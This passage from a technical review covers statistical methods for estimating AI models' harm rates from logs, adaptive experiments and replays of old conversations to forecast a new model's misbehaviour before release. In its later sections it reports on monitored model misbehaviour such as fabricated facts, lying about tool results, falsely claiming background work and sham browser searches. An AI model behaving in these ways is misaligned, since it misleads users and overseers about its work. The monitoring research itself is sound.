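These pooling methods assume that every version received prompts from the same population and that no hidden factor affected both the choice of version and the outcome. The second assumption often fails when people can choose between models. Suppose a company offers two models that give identical answers about medication. A detailed answer leads to harm for 1% of health professionals and 9% of other people, and half of all users are professionals, so the true rate is 5% for both models. If professionals make up 90% of the first model's users and 10% of the second's, the logged rates will be 1.8% and 8.2%. Importance weights cannot correct this difference, because every weight is 1 when the models give identical answers.

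Statisticians call such a log *confounded*. Jin and Syrgkanis (2026), in *The Partial Testimony of Logs*, propose combining it with two other sources. The first is a small experiment in which the company assigns models to users at random and records the outcomes, so that it can learn to score outputs without bias from users' choices. The second is a replay of stored prompts through each model. Under the paper's assumptions, these two sources are enough to determine how well each model would perform, and adding the log can make the estimate more precise.

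The assumptions are substantial. The outputs from the stored prompts must be of kinds that also occurred in the experiment, which is another form of the overlap condition. The experiment must sample from the population of interest. Hidden facts about the user may affect the output only through the recorded prompt. This limits the result to single exchanges, because in a longer conversation the user's next message depends on who the user is.

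Jin and Syrgkanis tested several ways of using the log to choose the best model for summarising each of 48 news articles. They measured regret, the average quality lost by not choosing the best model. With 2,000 logged records and 20 from a randomised experiment, regret was 0.0170 using the experiment alone and 0.0128 using the best method that included the log. With 200 randomised records, the experiment alone did slightly better, at 0.0121 against 0.0128. Jin and Syrgkanis created both the logs and the experiments by resampling stored outputs, so the number of randomised records at which the log stops helping could be very different in a real service.

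The doubly robust correction sometimes increased the error. With a predictor trained only on data from the experiment, adding the correction raised the typical error in estimates of each model's average score from 0.084 to 0.161. Each model had few randomised records, and the correction gave those records large weights.

### The best achievable error

Better statistics can only partly compensate for weak overlap. Landesberg and Narayan derive a minimum standard error for importance-weighted estimators. Take any group of responses, and let α be the share of the new model's responses in that group and β the share of the old model's. If σ is the smallest standard deviation of the outcome for any prompt and response in the group, the standard error is at least

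σ α / √(β n),

multiplied by a further factor of at least 1 if the two models distribute their responses differently within the group. In the example with 1,000 requests, the group is compliances, α is 0.5 and σ is 0.46. The minimum is 2.3 percentage points when the old model complies with 10% of requests and 23 points when it complies with 0.1%. Getting back to 2.3 points would take 100,000 requests.

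Wang, Agarwal and Dudík (2016), in *Optimal and Adaptive Off-policy Evaluation in Contextual Bandits*, prove a limit for every possible estimator. They consider the case where prompts hardly ever repeat and no predictor is guaranteed to become accurate. For outcomes on a fixed scale, such as harmful or harmless, the best achievable squared error in the worst case is then proportional to

(average of w²) / n.

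The importance-weighted and doubly robust estimators both reach this limit to within a constant factor. In the example, the average squared weight rises from 2.8 to 250 when the old model's compliance falls from 10% to 0.1%, so the same worst-case guarantee requires about 90 times as many records.

An accurate predictor can lower the error by accounting for why some prompts and responses are more harmful than others, but it cannot remove the remaining randomness in the labels, which the squared weights still magnify. Wang, Agarwal and Dudík also propose a compromise called SWITCH, which uses the predictor alone wherever the weights are too large. It often had much lower error in their tests on classification data. In a safety evaluation, however, the weights are large for responses that the new model gives much more often than the old one did, so the estimate would depend on the predictor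 where it had the fewest examples to learn from.

Where there is no overlap, the data can only give a range for the new model's rate of harmful responses. Suppose the old model always refused the same 900 requests, and the new model would comply with half of them, which is 45% of all its responses. The log has no examples of compliance with those requests, so it can't be used to estimate how often complying would be harmful. The new model's total rate could be anywhere from 1.5%, if none of those responses were harmful, to 46.5%, if all of them were. More records of the same refusals would not narrow that range.

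An evaluator can narrow the range by assuming that similar responses have similar outcomes. *Off-policy evaluation beyond overlap* (2023) limits how fast the expected outcome can change from one case to a nearby one, and derives upper and lower bounds from that limit. Estimating those bounds can take a lot of data, because in the worst case the squared error shrinks no faster than n^(−2/(d+2)), where n is the number of records and d is how many numbers describe each case. At that rate, with d = 10, halving the squared error takes 64 times as many records.

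### Using similarity or simulation instead

Xiang and colleagues' method, OTROPE, makes a similar assumption but produces a single estimate. It needs human labels for the old model's responses and unlabelled responses from the new model, but no token probabilities. A separate program turns each prompt and response into an embedding, a list of numbers that tends to be similar for texts with similar meanings. OTROPE then gives more weight to old responses whose embeddings are close to those of new responses. The final estimate is an automatic judge's average score for the new responses, plus the weighted average of the judge's errors on the old ones.

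The researchers estimated how often people would prefer a model's answers to those of its rivals. For GPT-4 on Chatbot Arena data, with a majority vote of small models as the judge, OTROPE's average error was 2.9 percentage points, compared with 13.0 for the doubly robust estimator and 41.4 for ordinary importance weighting. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet on another benchmark, OTROPE's error was 8.8 points, compared with 12.5 for the doubly robust estimator, and it varied widely between repetitions. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the older methods, because the researchers had no token probabilities and had to estimate the weights with a classifier.

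These results concern preferences in single exchanges. The assumption may hold less well for harm, since a correct and an incorrect step in a dangerous procedure can have nearly the same embedding. *Autoregressive Diffusion World Models for Off-Policy Evaluation of LLM Agents* (Liu, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) describes a related difficulty with agents, models that take a series of actions. Two descriptions of a situation that differ only by a "not" may have similar embeddings but lead to very different events.

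Agents also make the weights more extreme, because the ratios multiply over every action in a task. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, the weights spanned roughly 16 to 30 orders of magnitude. Their alternative is a *world model*, a program that learns from old records how an environment responds to actions. The new agent chooses an action, the world model generates the environment's response, and this repeats until the task ends. A second predictor scores each simulated attempt, and the average score over many attempts is the estimate.

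The researchers tested this on question answering, simulated science tasks, household tasks and online shopping. To get agents of different quality, they replaced 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of an agent's actions with random ones. They compared the estimated ranking with the ranking from real runs, using a correlation that is 1 for perfect agreement and −1 for a reversed order. The world model averaged 0.82 over six comparisons, the self-normalised estimator 0.48, the doubly robust estimator −0.15 and importance weighting −0.61.

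This is promising for choosing between agents, but five of the six comparisons ranked only five agents each, and telling a trained agent from one that acts at random is fairly easy. Liu and colleagues did not test whether the estimated scores themselves were accurate, and a developer would need accurate scores to report a rate of harm. The simulator also learns only from what earlier agents did, so if none of them deleted a user's backup, the records contain no example of what happens next.

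## Which confidence intervals remain valid after adaptive sampling?

The confidence interval around a weighted estimate can be wrong even if old records overlap well with what a new model will do and the weights are correct. The weights make the estimate right on average, but the interval also has to reflect how much estimates vary. After adaptive sampling, that variation depends on how chance results in early tests affected the choice of later ones.

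### How early luck changes the spread

*Confidence Intervals for Policy Evaluation in Adaptive Experiments* (Hadad, Hirshberg and colleagues, 2019) gives a two-stage example that is easy to adapt to safety testing. Suppose a company compares two sets of standing instructions for a model, A and B, on 2,000 risky requests. The model fails on 10% of requests under either set. The company assigns the first 1,000 requests to A or B at random with equal probability, then assigns each later request with 90% probability to whichever set has failed less often so far.

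To estimate A's failure rate, the company divides each failure under A by A's sampling probability at that moment, adds up the results and divides the total by 2,000. This estimate is unbiased. Its standard error is 0.85 percentage points if A is ahead at the halfway point and 1.7 points if A is behind, because each later failure under A then counts ten times.

The company could simply use the standard error for the path that the data took. But the luck that decided the path also moved the estimate. When A is ahead, it has usually had fewer failures than it deserved, so the estimate tends to be too low just when the interval is narrow. In large samples, a 95% upper limit on A's failure rate falls below the true rate in about 9% of the runs where A was ahead and 3% of those where it was behind. Overall, the limit is too low 5.9% of the time instead of 5%. (A two-sided interval keeps its 95%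 coverage here, because the errors in the two tails happen to offset each other.)

Sampling rules that keep adapting can make confidence intervals less reliable still. When Hadad and colleagues simulated Thompson sampling with three equally good options, the errors of the ordinary doubly robust estimator, divided by their estimated standard errors, were far from normally distributed.

### The stability condition

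Sampling is *stable* if one could predict, before seeing any data, roughly how many samples each option will receive in a long experiment. Formally, if N is the number of samples an option has received after T rounds, there must be a non-random sequence n, also depending on T, such that

N / n → 1 in probability as T grows.

Lai and Wei proved in 1982 that a condition of this kind restores the usual normal approximation. Weighted estimators need a similar condition on their variance. The sum of the terms' variances, each conditional on the past, must approach 1 when divided by its expected value.

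*Statistical Inference under Adaptive Sampling with LinUCB* (Fan, Tan and Wei, 2025) reviews which algorithms are stable. UCB, the family that includes UCB1, is stable, but the remaining bias shrinks so slowly that the approximation can need a very large sample. Thompson sampling is not stable in general, but becomes stable if the designer inflates its uncertainty by a logarithmic factor.

Most of the failures occur because options are tied. Zhang and colleagues found that Thompson sampling is unstable when two options are equally good. UCB and ε-greedy (which usually picks the best-looking option and otherwise picks at random) have the same instability if they update only after each large batch.

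### When adaptivity can be ignored

Stability is sufficient for a valid interval, but not always necessary. In *Demistifying Inference after Adaptive Experiments*, Bibaut and Kallus (2024) consider a rule that samples two equally good options evenly for a while, then gives the apparent winner a fixed high probability for the rest of the experiment. Nobody can predict which option will win, so the sample counts are not stable.

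The ordinary average still follows a bell curve in large samples if the initial phase's share of the experiment shrinks toward zero as the experiment grows. The early results determine how later data are sampled, but there are too few of them to have much effect on the final average. If the initial phase takes up half the experiment, the early results affect both the later sampling and the final average, so the average no longer follows a bell curve.

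The importance-weighted estimator fails even when the initial phase is very short, because it divides by the total number of rounds instead of the option's own sample count. If the losing option keeps a 10% chance of selection, each of its later terms has about nine times the variance of the winner's.

A developer can therefore ignore adaptivity if the sample counts are almost independent of the results being averaged. This is hard to establish in practice. Hadad and colleagues point out that how soon an algorithm settles depends on the unknown gaps between options, and that experiments with a limited budget rarely collect much data after it does.

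### Weighting records to stabilise the variance

Hadad and colleagues repair the interval by adding a second set of weights to the doubly robust estimator. For round t, let e be the option's sampling probability, Y the outcome and m a prediction based only on earlier rounds. The score for the round is

Γ = m + (1/e)(Y − m) if the rule chose the option, and Γ = m otherwise.

The estimate is Σ hΓ / Σ h, where h is the new weight. A simple choice is h = √e. With an accurate prediction, the variance of a score is proportional to 1/e, so multiplying the score by √e gives every round the same variance. The total variance of the weighted scores is then the same on every path. The 95% interval is

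estimate ± 1.96 × √(Σ h²(Γ − estimate)²) / Σ h.

In the example with two sets of instructions, A's later scores get a weight of 0.95 if A is ahead and 0.32 if it is behind, compared with 0.71 for the first half. With accurate predictions, the standard error is 0.81 points when A is ahead and 1.31 when it is behind. Without the extra weights, these would be 0.84 and 1.64. The interval's width still depends on whether A is ahead, but its errors now follow the bell curve that the 1.96 is based on.

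Other weights can make the interval narrower. Hadad and colleagues treat the total variance as a fixed budget and let each round spend a fraction λ of what remains. Their preferred choice is

λ = e / (T − t + 1) + (1 − e) t^(−α) / [t^(−α) + (T^(1−α) − t^(1−α)) / (1 − α)].

The first term suits an option that the algorithm will keep choosing, and the second suits one whose sampling probability will shrink like t^(−α). The formula mixes them according to the current sampling probability.

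The analyst must know the sampling probability for every round and decide in advance when the experiment will end. The probabilities may shrink, but no faster than t^(−α) for some α below 1. The outcomes must also come from a population that does not change.

In simulations with three options, these weighted intervals had roughly the intended coverage. Standard intervals around the ordinary average contained the true value far too rarely when the options were equal or nearly equal. Unweighted doubly robust intervals were much wider than the weighted ones. The weighted method did not need a huge sample of every option, since the worst option received only about 50 observations in 100,000 rounds when the gaps between options were large.

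When the sampling rule also takes account of the situation, such as the type of request, the weights need to reflect the new rule that the analyst wants to evaluate. Zhan, Hadad and colleagues (2021), in *Off-Policy Evaluation via Adaptive Weighting with Data from Contextual Bandits*, measure the difficulty of a record by

v = Σ π² / e,

where π is the new rule's probability of choosing an option in that situation, e is the old rule's, and the sum runs over the options. Weights of 1/√v stabilise the variance, while weights of 1/v aim to minimise it. Their proof of valid intervals covers only the first kind, and requires 1/e to stay close to its average over repeated experiments. Ties can violate that requirement.

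Their simulations calculated v either separately for each situation or as an average over all of them. Both versions had the intended coverage when the options differed, but only the averaged version had it when the options were equal. On 86 classification datasets, adaptive weighting usually reduced the typical error, often by half. *Post-Contextual-Bandit Inference* (2021) presents a version that estimates the variances directly, which avoids the requirement on 1/e. But as Bibaut and Kallus explain, this version limits how complicated the sampling rule can be.

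### Regressions, batches and deterministic rules

A developer may want to know how the failure rate varies with the language or length of a request, which calls for a regression. Zhang, Janson and Murphy (2021), in *Statistical Inference with M-Estimators on Adaptively Collected Data*, extend the weighting to M-estimators, a broad class that chooses the parameters θ giving the best total score for fit. Ordinary and logistic regression both belong to it. Their version maximises

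Σ √(π_s / e) × fit(θ; record),

where π_s is a reference probability, fixed in advance, for the action taken. Equal probabilities for all actions are the default. Squaring the weight gives π_s / e, an ordinary importance weight, so the variance behaves as if the reference rule had collected the data.

This method again requires recorded sampling probabilities, as well as a correct regression model. The main proof also requires these probabilities to stay above a fixed minimum. In simulations of Thompson sampling with a 5% minimum sampling probability, unweighted 90% confidence regions contained the true parameters less than 90% of the time, and more data did not help. The weighted regions had reliable coverage and, in the linear case, were much smaller than two alternatives.

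The argument assumes each new situation is independent of earlier actions, but in a long conversation with a chatbot, the user's next message depends on the model's last reply. The weights would then have to include the probability of that message, which a developer would not normally know.

If the data came in a few large batches, the analyst can avoid sampling probabilities altogether. Zhang and colleagues' earlier method compares two options within each batch and divides the error of each comparison by that batch's standard error. The resulting numbers approximately follow the same bell curve in every batch, even when earlier results determined how many samples each option received. With B batches, the interval for the difference is

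Σ(D / SE) / Σ(1 / SE) ± 1.96 × √B / Σ(1 / SE),

where D is the difference measured in a batch.

In the earlier example, the estimated difference between A and B has a standard error of 1.9 points in the first half and 3.2 in the second. Combining the two estimates this way gives a standard error of 1.7 points, about 15% larger than the one from pooling all the data. But pooling would mix requests from the two halves, and the failure rate might have changed between them because of new users or a new type of attack. The batch method still works after such a change, as long as the difference between A and B stays the same.

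Sampling probabilities are also of little use when the rule is deterministic given the past, as with UCB1, because the probability of each choice is then 0 or 1. For linear models, *Accurate Inference for Adaptive Linear Models* (2017) proposes *decorrelation*. It adds a correction to the ordinary regression estimate b:

corrected b = b + W(y − Xb).

Here y holds the outcomes and each row of X describes a case. The analyst builds the matrix W one column at a time, in the order in which the data arrived. The column for a case x is

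w = (I − W_old X_old) x / (λ + |x|²),

where "old" means the part built from earlier cases, I is the identity matrix and λ is a tuning number. Each column depends only on cases already seen, so later outcomes cannot affect it. The analyst needs the order of the data, an estimate of the noise and a lower bound on how much the rule explored.

For the average of a single option, the first result gets a correction weight of 1/(λ + 1), and each later one gets λ/(λ + 1) times the weight before it. If λ is 99, the hundredth result has 37% of the first one's weight, and the interval can never be narrower than one from about 199 ordinary results, however much data arrives. A smaller λ puts more weight on the earliest results. In Zhang and colleagues' simulations, coverage was very sensitive to such tuning choices.

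### Rerunning the collection rule

Instead of forcing the errors into a bell curve, an analyst can simulate how they are actually distributed. Cho, Bibaut and Kallus (2025), in *Simulation-Based Inference for Adaptive Experiments*, use the following procedure for an option's average:

1. Choose a candidate value for the true average.
2. Rerun the original sampling rule many times on artificial outcomes, using the candidate value for that option and estimated averages for the others.
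3. Keep the candidate if the average in the real data falls within the middle 95% of the simulated averages.
4. Repeat for a grid of candidates. The ones that remain form the interval.

The estimates for the other options need to be raised slightly, so the researchers add log log N / √N to each, where N is the number of samples from that option. In designs that favour high averages, the simulated rule then gives fewer samples to the option under study, which makes the interval more conservative. Without the adjustment, the error rate in one simple design was up to 12 percentage points higher than intended.

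The analyst needs the exact sampling rule in a form that can be rerun, but the rule can be deterministic. With 200 candidate values and 1,000 runs for each, the procedure simulates 200,000 experiments. This is feasible because the simulations only draw artificial passes and failures, without calling the language model.

In tests with three options and 200 to 1,600 rounds, coverage was similar to that of other large-sample methods, and intervals for the worst option were up to 50% narrower. In a reanalysis of an online survey of 1,000 people about ballot proposals, some intervals were up to 0.1 narrower than those from the best alternative, on a scale from 0 to 1, while others were up to 0.059 wider. The proof covers only certain designs, including UCB and two-option explore-then-commit.

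*Bandit Simulation for Average Reward Inference* (Praharaj, Chang and colleagues, 2026) addresses a different target, the average result of running an adaptive rule again. A company might want this figure if it plans to reuse an automatic system that shifts traffic between models. The method fits a simulator to the old data, runs the rule in it many times and widens the confidence interval to allow for simulator error.

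If the old data were themselves collected adaptively, the guarantee requires that the old rule explored every option sufficiently, and the interval is wider. With three pass-or-fail options and the same uncertainty in the simulator, a 95% interval is 43% wider than the version for non-adaptive data. In simulations with 90% intervals, the method had reliable coverage where the coverage of standard off-policy methods was often too low, although its intervals were generally wider.

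### Checking a release every day

The methods so far assume that the analyst decides in advance when to stop. A team releasing a model in stages will probably check the results every day and stop or expand the release once the results seem clear. A 95% *confidence sequence* allows this because it is a series of intervals with at least a 95% probability that all of them contain the true value.

One way to construct a confidence sequence is to imagine a gambler who starts with $1 and bets against the claim that the failure rate is, say, 10%. If the claim is true, the odds are fair, and the chance that the gambler's money ever reaches $20 is at most 1 in 20. The sequence contains every rate against which the gambler has not yet reached $20.

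Suppose the team checks 1,000 randomly chosen risky requests a day for 20 days, and the true failure rate is 10% throughout. A common large-sample formula for the half-width of a confidence sequence after n checks is

s × √[ ((n + k) / n²) × ln((n + k) / (0.05² k)) ],

where s is the standard deviation and k is a number chosen in advance that determines when the sequence is tightest. The table uses k = 1,000 and s = 0.3, and compares the result with recalculating an ordinary 95% interval each day.

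| Day | Half-width of ordinary interval | Chance that an ordinary interval has missed the true rate by now | Half-width of confidence sequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.9 points | 5% | 3.5 points |
| 5 | 0.8 points | 14% | 1.3 points |
| 10 | 0.6 points | 19% | 0.9 points |
| 20 | 0.4 points | 25% | 0.7 points |

The chance that the confidence sequence ever excludes the true rate is below about 5%. If the team kept recalculating ordinary intervals forever as new data arrived, one of them would eventually exclude it.

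The wider intervals delay decisions. Suppose the team may expand the release once it has shown that the failure rate is below 10%, and the measured rate stays at 9%. An ordinary interval would exclude 10% on day 4, but it would be valid only if the team had planned to check the results on that day alone. The confidence sequence would exclude 10% on day 8, and the team could then expand without further correction for repeated checks.

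A confidence sequence can also remain valid under adaptive allocation between options. Bibaut and Kallus explain that the results from one option are still independent draws, and only their number depends on the past. An analyst can therefore calculate an ordinary confidence sequence from that option's results without knowing the sampling probabilities. Hadad and colleagues found such intervals conservative and often wide, but the intervals work with any sampling rule, including deterministic ones. The analyst must know some limit on the outcomes, and pass-or-fail results always have one.

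*Anytime-valid off-policy inference for contextual bandits* (2022) gives confidence sequences for off-policy evaluation that remain valid when the earlier sampling rule changes after every result. The gambler can bet on the importance-weighted outcomes instead of the original ones, because the expected value of each weighted outcome, given the past, is the candidate's failure rate. The method requires recorded sampling probabilities and overlap at every step.

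*Off-policy Confidence Sequences* (2021) gives confidence intervals whose coverage is guaranteed at any sample size. In experiments, they were not much wider than intervals designed for a single look at the data. However, no theory predicted their width, so a developer could not easily calculate in advance how much data a release decision would need.

### Limits that better statistics cannot remove

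If a sampling rule gives an option only a few samples, no statistical method can recover the missing information. For example, UCB1 tests a clearly worse option so rarely that the option's standard error shrinks by only about 29% between round 1,000 and round 1,000,000.

Fan and colleagues found a similar problem with LinUCB, a version of UCB that describes each action by a list of features. In the setting they studied, the algorithm concentrates on actions close to the best one and learns little about how other features affect the outcome. After T observations, the error in estimating those effects shrinks as T^(−1/4) instead of the usual T^(−1/2), so halving it takes 16 times as much data instead of four times.

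A confidence sequence must contain the true value at every sample size n, so its width cannot keep shrinking faster than the largest errors of the running average. By the law of the iterated logarithm, those errors repeatedly come close to σ√(2 log log n / n), where σ is the standard deviation of the results.

Most of these intervals are designed for an option chosen in advance, so reporting only the worst category is a separate problem. With 20 categories, a simple remedy is to calculate a 99.75% interval for each. A normal interval at that level is about 54% wider than a 95% one.

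Data collected by unknown rules is probably the hardest case for safety teams. A human tester who follows hunches leaves no record of sampling probabilities, and nobody can rerun the tester's decisions in a simulation. A confidence sequence for each category remains valid if every attempt is a fresh draw from the same set of prompts. But testers usually rewrite their prompts after seeing what failed, so the fiftieth attempt may be much more effective than the first. The team then needs a new random sample to estimate the failure rate.

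| Situation | Suitable method | What the analyst needs | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early results changed the sampling, but were a tiny share of the data | Ordinary average and interval | Sample counts and a fixed end date | Fails if adaptation lasted longer |
| Random choices with known probabilities | Doubly robust scores with stabilising weights | Every sampling probability and a fixed end date | Probabilities must not shrink too fast |
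| Failure rate depends on features of the request | Weighted M-estimator | Sampling probabilities and a correct regression model | Does not suit long conversations |
| Comparison of two options in a few large batches | Batch-wise standardisation | Batch and option for each result | Somewhat wider than pooling |
| Deterministic rule and a linear model | Decorrelation | Order of the data and a lower bound on exploration | Sensitive to tuning |
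| Deterministic rule that can run again | Simulation | The exact rule | Proof covers only some designs |
| Daily checks or unplanned stopping | Confidence sequence | Outcomes in order, plus sampling probabilities for off-policy use | Wider intervals and later decisions |
| Testers chose and rewrote prompts freely | New random sample | A defined population of requests | Cost of new tests and labels |

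## How well does replaying old conversations predict a new model's behaviour?

A developer who can run the new model can replay old conversations and have it write its own replies instead of reusing the old model's. This avoids extreme importance weights. Most of the evidence on how well replay works comes from Williams and colleagues, who call their version *deployment simulation*. Three of them had outlined the approach in a December 2025 blog post, *Sidestepping evaluation awareness and anticipating misalignment with production evaluations*. A year later, OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) still listed it among the company's methods.

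### From old conversations to a checked forecast

The procedure has five steps:

1. Pick user messages uniformly at random from recent conversations with the old model. Keep each conversation up to that message (the *prefix*) and delete the rest.
2. Have the new model write one reply to each prefix, in a setting as close as possible to the real product.
3. Run an automated audit over the replies to look for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet.
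4. Fix the instructions for an AI grader for each kind of misbehaviour, then count how often it flags the new replies. That rate is the forecast.
5. After release, run the same grader on real conversations with the new model. Check whether the audit missed anything, whether each rate moved in the forecast direction and how close the forecast came.

To see what this fixes, let h be a prefix, and let D_X and D_Y be the mixes of prefixes that arise when people use the new model X and the old model Y. The real rate and the replay rate are then

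r(X) = average, over h from D_X, of the chance that X replies badly to h

r(X → Y) = average, over h from D_Y, of the chance that X replies badly to h.

X writes the reply in both cases, so the replies need no weights. Replay can also show behaviour that the old model never produced.

However, the prefixes still come from Y, so a prefix from the middle of a conversation contains Y's earlier replies and users' responses to them. Reweighting the prefixes would bring back the extreme weights, because the probability ratios would multiply over every earlier reply. It also wouldn't correct the first message, which people word to suit the model too. Deployment simulation therefore leaves the prefixes unchanged and accepts some error.

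### Forecasts for the GPT-5 series

The study used about 200,000 conversations each from GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, and about 700,000 from GPT-5.4. The researchers made the GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 forecasts after the fact, and the GPT-5.4 forecasts without seeing the outcome. GPT-5 checked the last reply of each conversation for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Eleven concern content, such as hate or help with violent crime. Most of the other nine concern dishonest conduct, such as inventing a tool's result or claiming to be working in the background.

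Williams and colleagues compared replay with two alternatives. One was Challenging Prompts, OpenAI's tests made of prompts that earlier models had failed on. These tests cover only nine of the content categories. The other was to assume that every rate would stay the same as the previous model's. The table shows how often replay and Challenging Prompts correctly predicted whether a rate would rise or fall.

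| Change in the real rate | Cases | Replay correct | Challenging Prompts correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 1.5 times | 13 | 12 (92%) | 7 (54%) |
| Smaller | 14 | 8 (57%) | 9 (64%) |

For small changes, neither method did much better than chance. For large changes, replay was clearly more accurate, although three of the six misses by Challenging Prompts came from one category, extremism. No model failed any of the extremism test prompts, so Challenging Prompts predicted no change each time. Without extremism, replay was right on 9 of 10 large changes and Challenging Prompts on 7 of 10.

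Forecasting the rates themselves is harder. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5, so a true rate of 10 per 100,000 would typically be forecast as 15 or 6.7. Across 60 combinations of category and release, the forecast and real rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. A high correlation is easy to get here, because some kinds of misbehaviour are a hundred times more common than others in every release, and almost any forecast will reflect that difference. For GPT-5.4, the published rates give a correlation of about 0.88 for replay and 0.87 for reusing GPT-5.2's rates, with a median error of about a factor of 1.5 for both.

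The formal test found no advantage over assuming no change. Williams and colleagues scored each forecast rate p by how surprising it made the real count, K flagged replies out of N:

−[K ln p + (N − K) ln(1 − p)] / N.

Replay had the better (lower) score in 11 of 20 categories but a slightly worse average. The p-value was 0.66, meaning that if the two methods were equally good, a result at least this favourable to replay would occur about two times in three.

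Common kinds of misbehaviour affect this score the most. Replay predicted 127 cases of fabricated facts per 100,000 replies, but the real figure was 322, and that one error accounted for more than the whole shortfall. Its prediction for lying about tools was much closer, at 198 cases compared with a real figure of 207, even though GPT-5.2's rate had been 65.

Williams and colleagues point out that replay came closer than the no-change assumption in eight of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5. In the nine steadier categories, replay came closer in three. Large changes matter most for a release decision, but a developer can't know beforehand which categories will change that much. Selecting those categories afterwards also biases the comparison against the no-change assumption, because it is then wrong by a factor of at least 1.5 in every one.

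Before release, a developer knows which forecasts differ from the old model's record. Eight of the 20 GPT-5.4 forecasts differed from GPT-5.2's real rate by a factor of at least 1.5, and in five of those the real rate moved in the forecast direction. In the other three, which were harassment, fabricated facts and calculator hacking (the sham browser searches that appeared with GPT-5.1), the forecast was lower than the old rate but the real rate rose.

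Comparing two replays is safer than comparing a replay with a real rate. The direction results in the table compare simulated rates for the old and new models, so a fault common to both simulations largely cancels. For harassment, the simulated rate fell only slightly, from 37.6 to 36.5 per 100,000. The new model's simulated rate looked like a large improvement only when compared with GPT-5.2's real rate of 56.0.

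### How the forecasts changed

OpenAI registered its first GPT-5.4 forecasts on March 6, 2026, before the model's release. After the release, the team made the simulation more realistic and registered new forecasts on April 20. The team did not look at the outcomes until April 21, so the results could not have influenced the new forecasts, but these forecasts came too late to inform the decision to release the model. The categories, the tests and the measurement window (7 to 21 days after release) stayed the same.

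After seeing the outcomes, the researchers found two mistakes that had made replay look better by comparison. A programming error had made the Challenging Prompts estimates worse. The registered rate of fabricated facts for GPT-5.2 was 74 per 100,000 when it should have been 267.7, which made the no-change assumption look much worse than it was.

| Version | Replay against no change | Replay against Challenging Prompts |
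|---|---|---|
| March 6, before release | Better in 11 of 20, p = 0.64 | Better in 7 of 9, p = 0.13 |
| April 20, outcomes unseen | Better in 12 of 20, p = 0.20 | Better in 8 of 9, p = 0.006 |
| Final, after corrections | Better in 11 of 20, p = 0.66 | Better in 6 of 9, p = 0.047 |

The mistyped rate accounts for the entire change from 0.20 to 0.66. The final 0.047 would normally count as significant, but Williams and colleagues say it should not be treated as confirmatory because they fixed the baseline after seeing the results. The March forecasts most resemble what a developer would have before a release, and they did not convincingly beat either alternative. To their credit, the researchers published all three versions, even though both corrections were unfavourable to their own method.

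### Where the errors came from

A forecast can fail because the simulation differs from the real product or because the old prefixes differ from the new ones. Williams and colleagues separated these causes by also replaying GPT-5.4 on its own conversations. They made three comparisons:

- r(5.4 → 5.4) against r(5.4). The model and the source of the prefixes are the same, so any gap comes from the simulated environment.
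- r(5.4 → 5.2) against r(5.4 → 5.4). The model and the environment are the same, so any gap comes from the prefixes.
- r(5.4 → 5.2) against r(5.4). This is the full forecast error.

The first two ratios multiply to give the third:

r(5.4 → 5.2) / r(5.4) = [r(5.4 → 5.4) / r(5.4)] × [r(5.4 → 5.2) / r(5.4 → 5.4)].

Errors from the environment and from the old prefixes can cancel. Suppose the real rate is 20 per 100,000, same-model replay gives 10, and replay on old prefixes gives 20. The forecast is then perfect, but only because the environment halved the rate and the old prefixes doubled it.

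Calculator hacking produced the largest error. Replay forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times higher. GPT-5.2's rate had been 11.0, so a developer would have expected the problem to fall by about 85%, but it tripled. Williams and colleagues report that with a perfect environment, the largest error in any category would have been a factor of about 2.5. So when GPT-5.4 continued its own conversations, replay can have found at most about 4 cases per 100,000 (2.5 × 1.7), which means the simulation missed at least seven of every eight.

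The researchers suspect that the main cause was sampling replies through a different software system from the one that serves ChatGPT, which they have since stopped doing. A behaviour that involves the browser could well be sensitive to such differences. GPT-5.4 was the last ChatGPT release in the study, so the results don't show how much the change helped.

A developer can do this split for a new model only after release, because the split requires the new model's real conversations. Before release, though, the developer can replay the old model on its own conversations. If r(5.2 → 5.2) is far from r(5.2) for some kind of misbehaviour, the forecast for that kind deserves little trust.

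Using more recent prefixes may also help. The study's GPT-5.2 conversations ended on January 31, and the GPT-5.4 measurements began on March 12. In the typical category, misbehaviour rates varied more from week to week under one model than between one model and the next, although the largest changes came with new models. Part of the weekly variation may come from changes OpenAI made, such as new standing instructions for the model.

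The same grader produced both the forecasts and the real rates, so a good match shows only that replay can predict what the grader will flag. A forecast can look accurate even if the grader misses many cases.

The audit for new kinds of misbehaviour has had one real trial. When the researchers later ran it on a simulated GPT-5.1 release, it found calculator hacking. They call this limited evidence, since the behaviour was fairly common. (Replay also can't be expected to measure anything rarer than about one in 200,000 messages.)

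### Simulated tools for agents

An agent's task can involve hundreds of tool calls that read or change files, websites and other systems. Running an unreleased model on the live systems could cause the harm the developer wants to forecast, and restoring every outside system to its earlier state is often impossible. Williams and colleagues instead used another language model to simulate the tools. It reads the agent's command and writes the result the real tool would probably have returned.

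One test used about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI employees, with a simulator supplying the results of commands. The simulator could see the original session, so that a command repeated from it got the same result as before. It also had a copy of the code as it stood at the time, where it could run commands that needed no network. It could consult a database of past commands and results to see what real output looked like, and it had read-only access to network services.

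To measure realism, the researchers showed GPT-5.4 a real continuation and a simulated one and asked which was real. It chose the simulated one in 11.6% of pairs without the extra help and in 49.5% with all of it, close to the 50% expected from guessing. A stronger judge might still see a difference.

When GPT-5.4 replayed its own sessions with these tools, it misbehaved at close to the real rates, which suggests that good engineering can remove much of the environment error. Predicting a new model's behaviour is harder, because the original session is less useful once the new model acts differently from its predecessor. The researchers forecast that GPT-5.5 would misbehave more than GPT-5.4 in most categories, but the published comparison contains no real GPT-5.5 rates to check this against.

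### Replaying public conversations

Outside researchers can't see ChatGPT's logs, but they can replay public conversations. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) describes how OpenAI tested this approach with WildChat, a collection of a million conversations from April 2023 to May 2024. The users had free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and agreed to the release of their chats.

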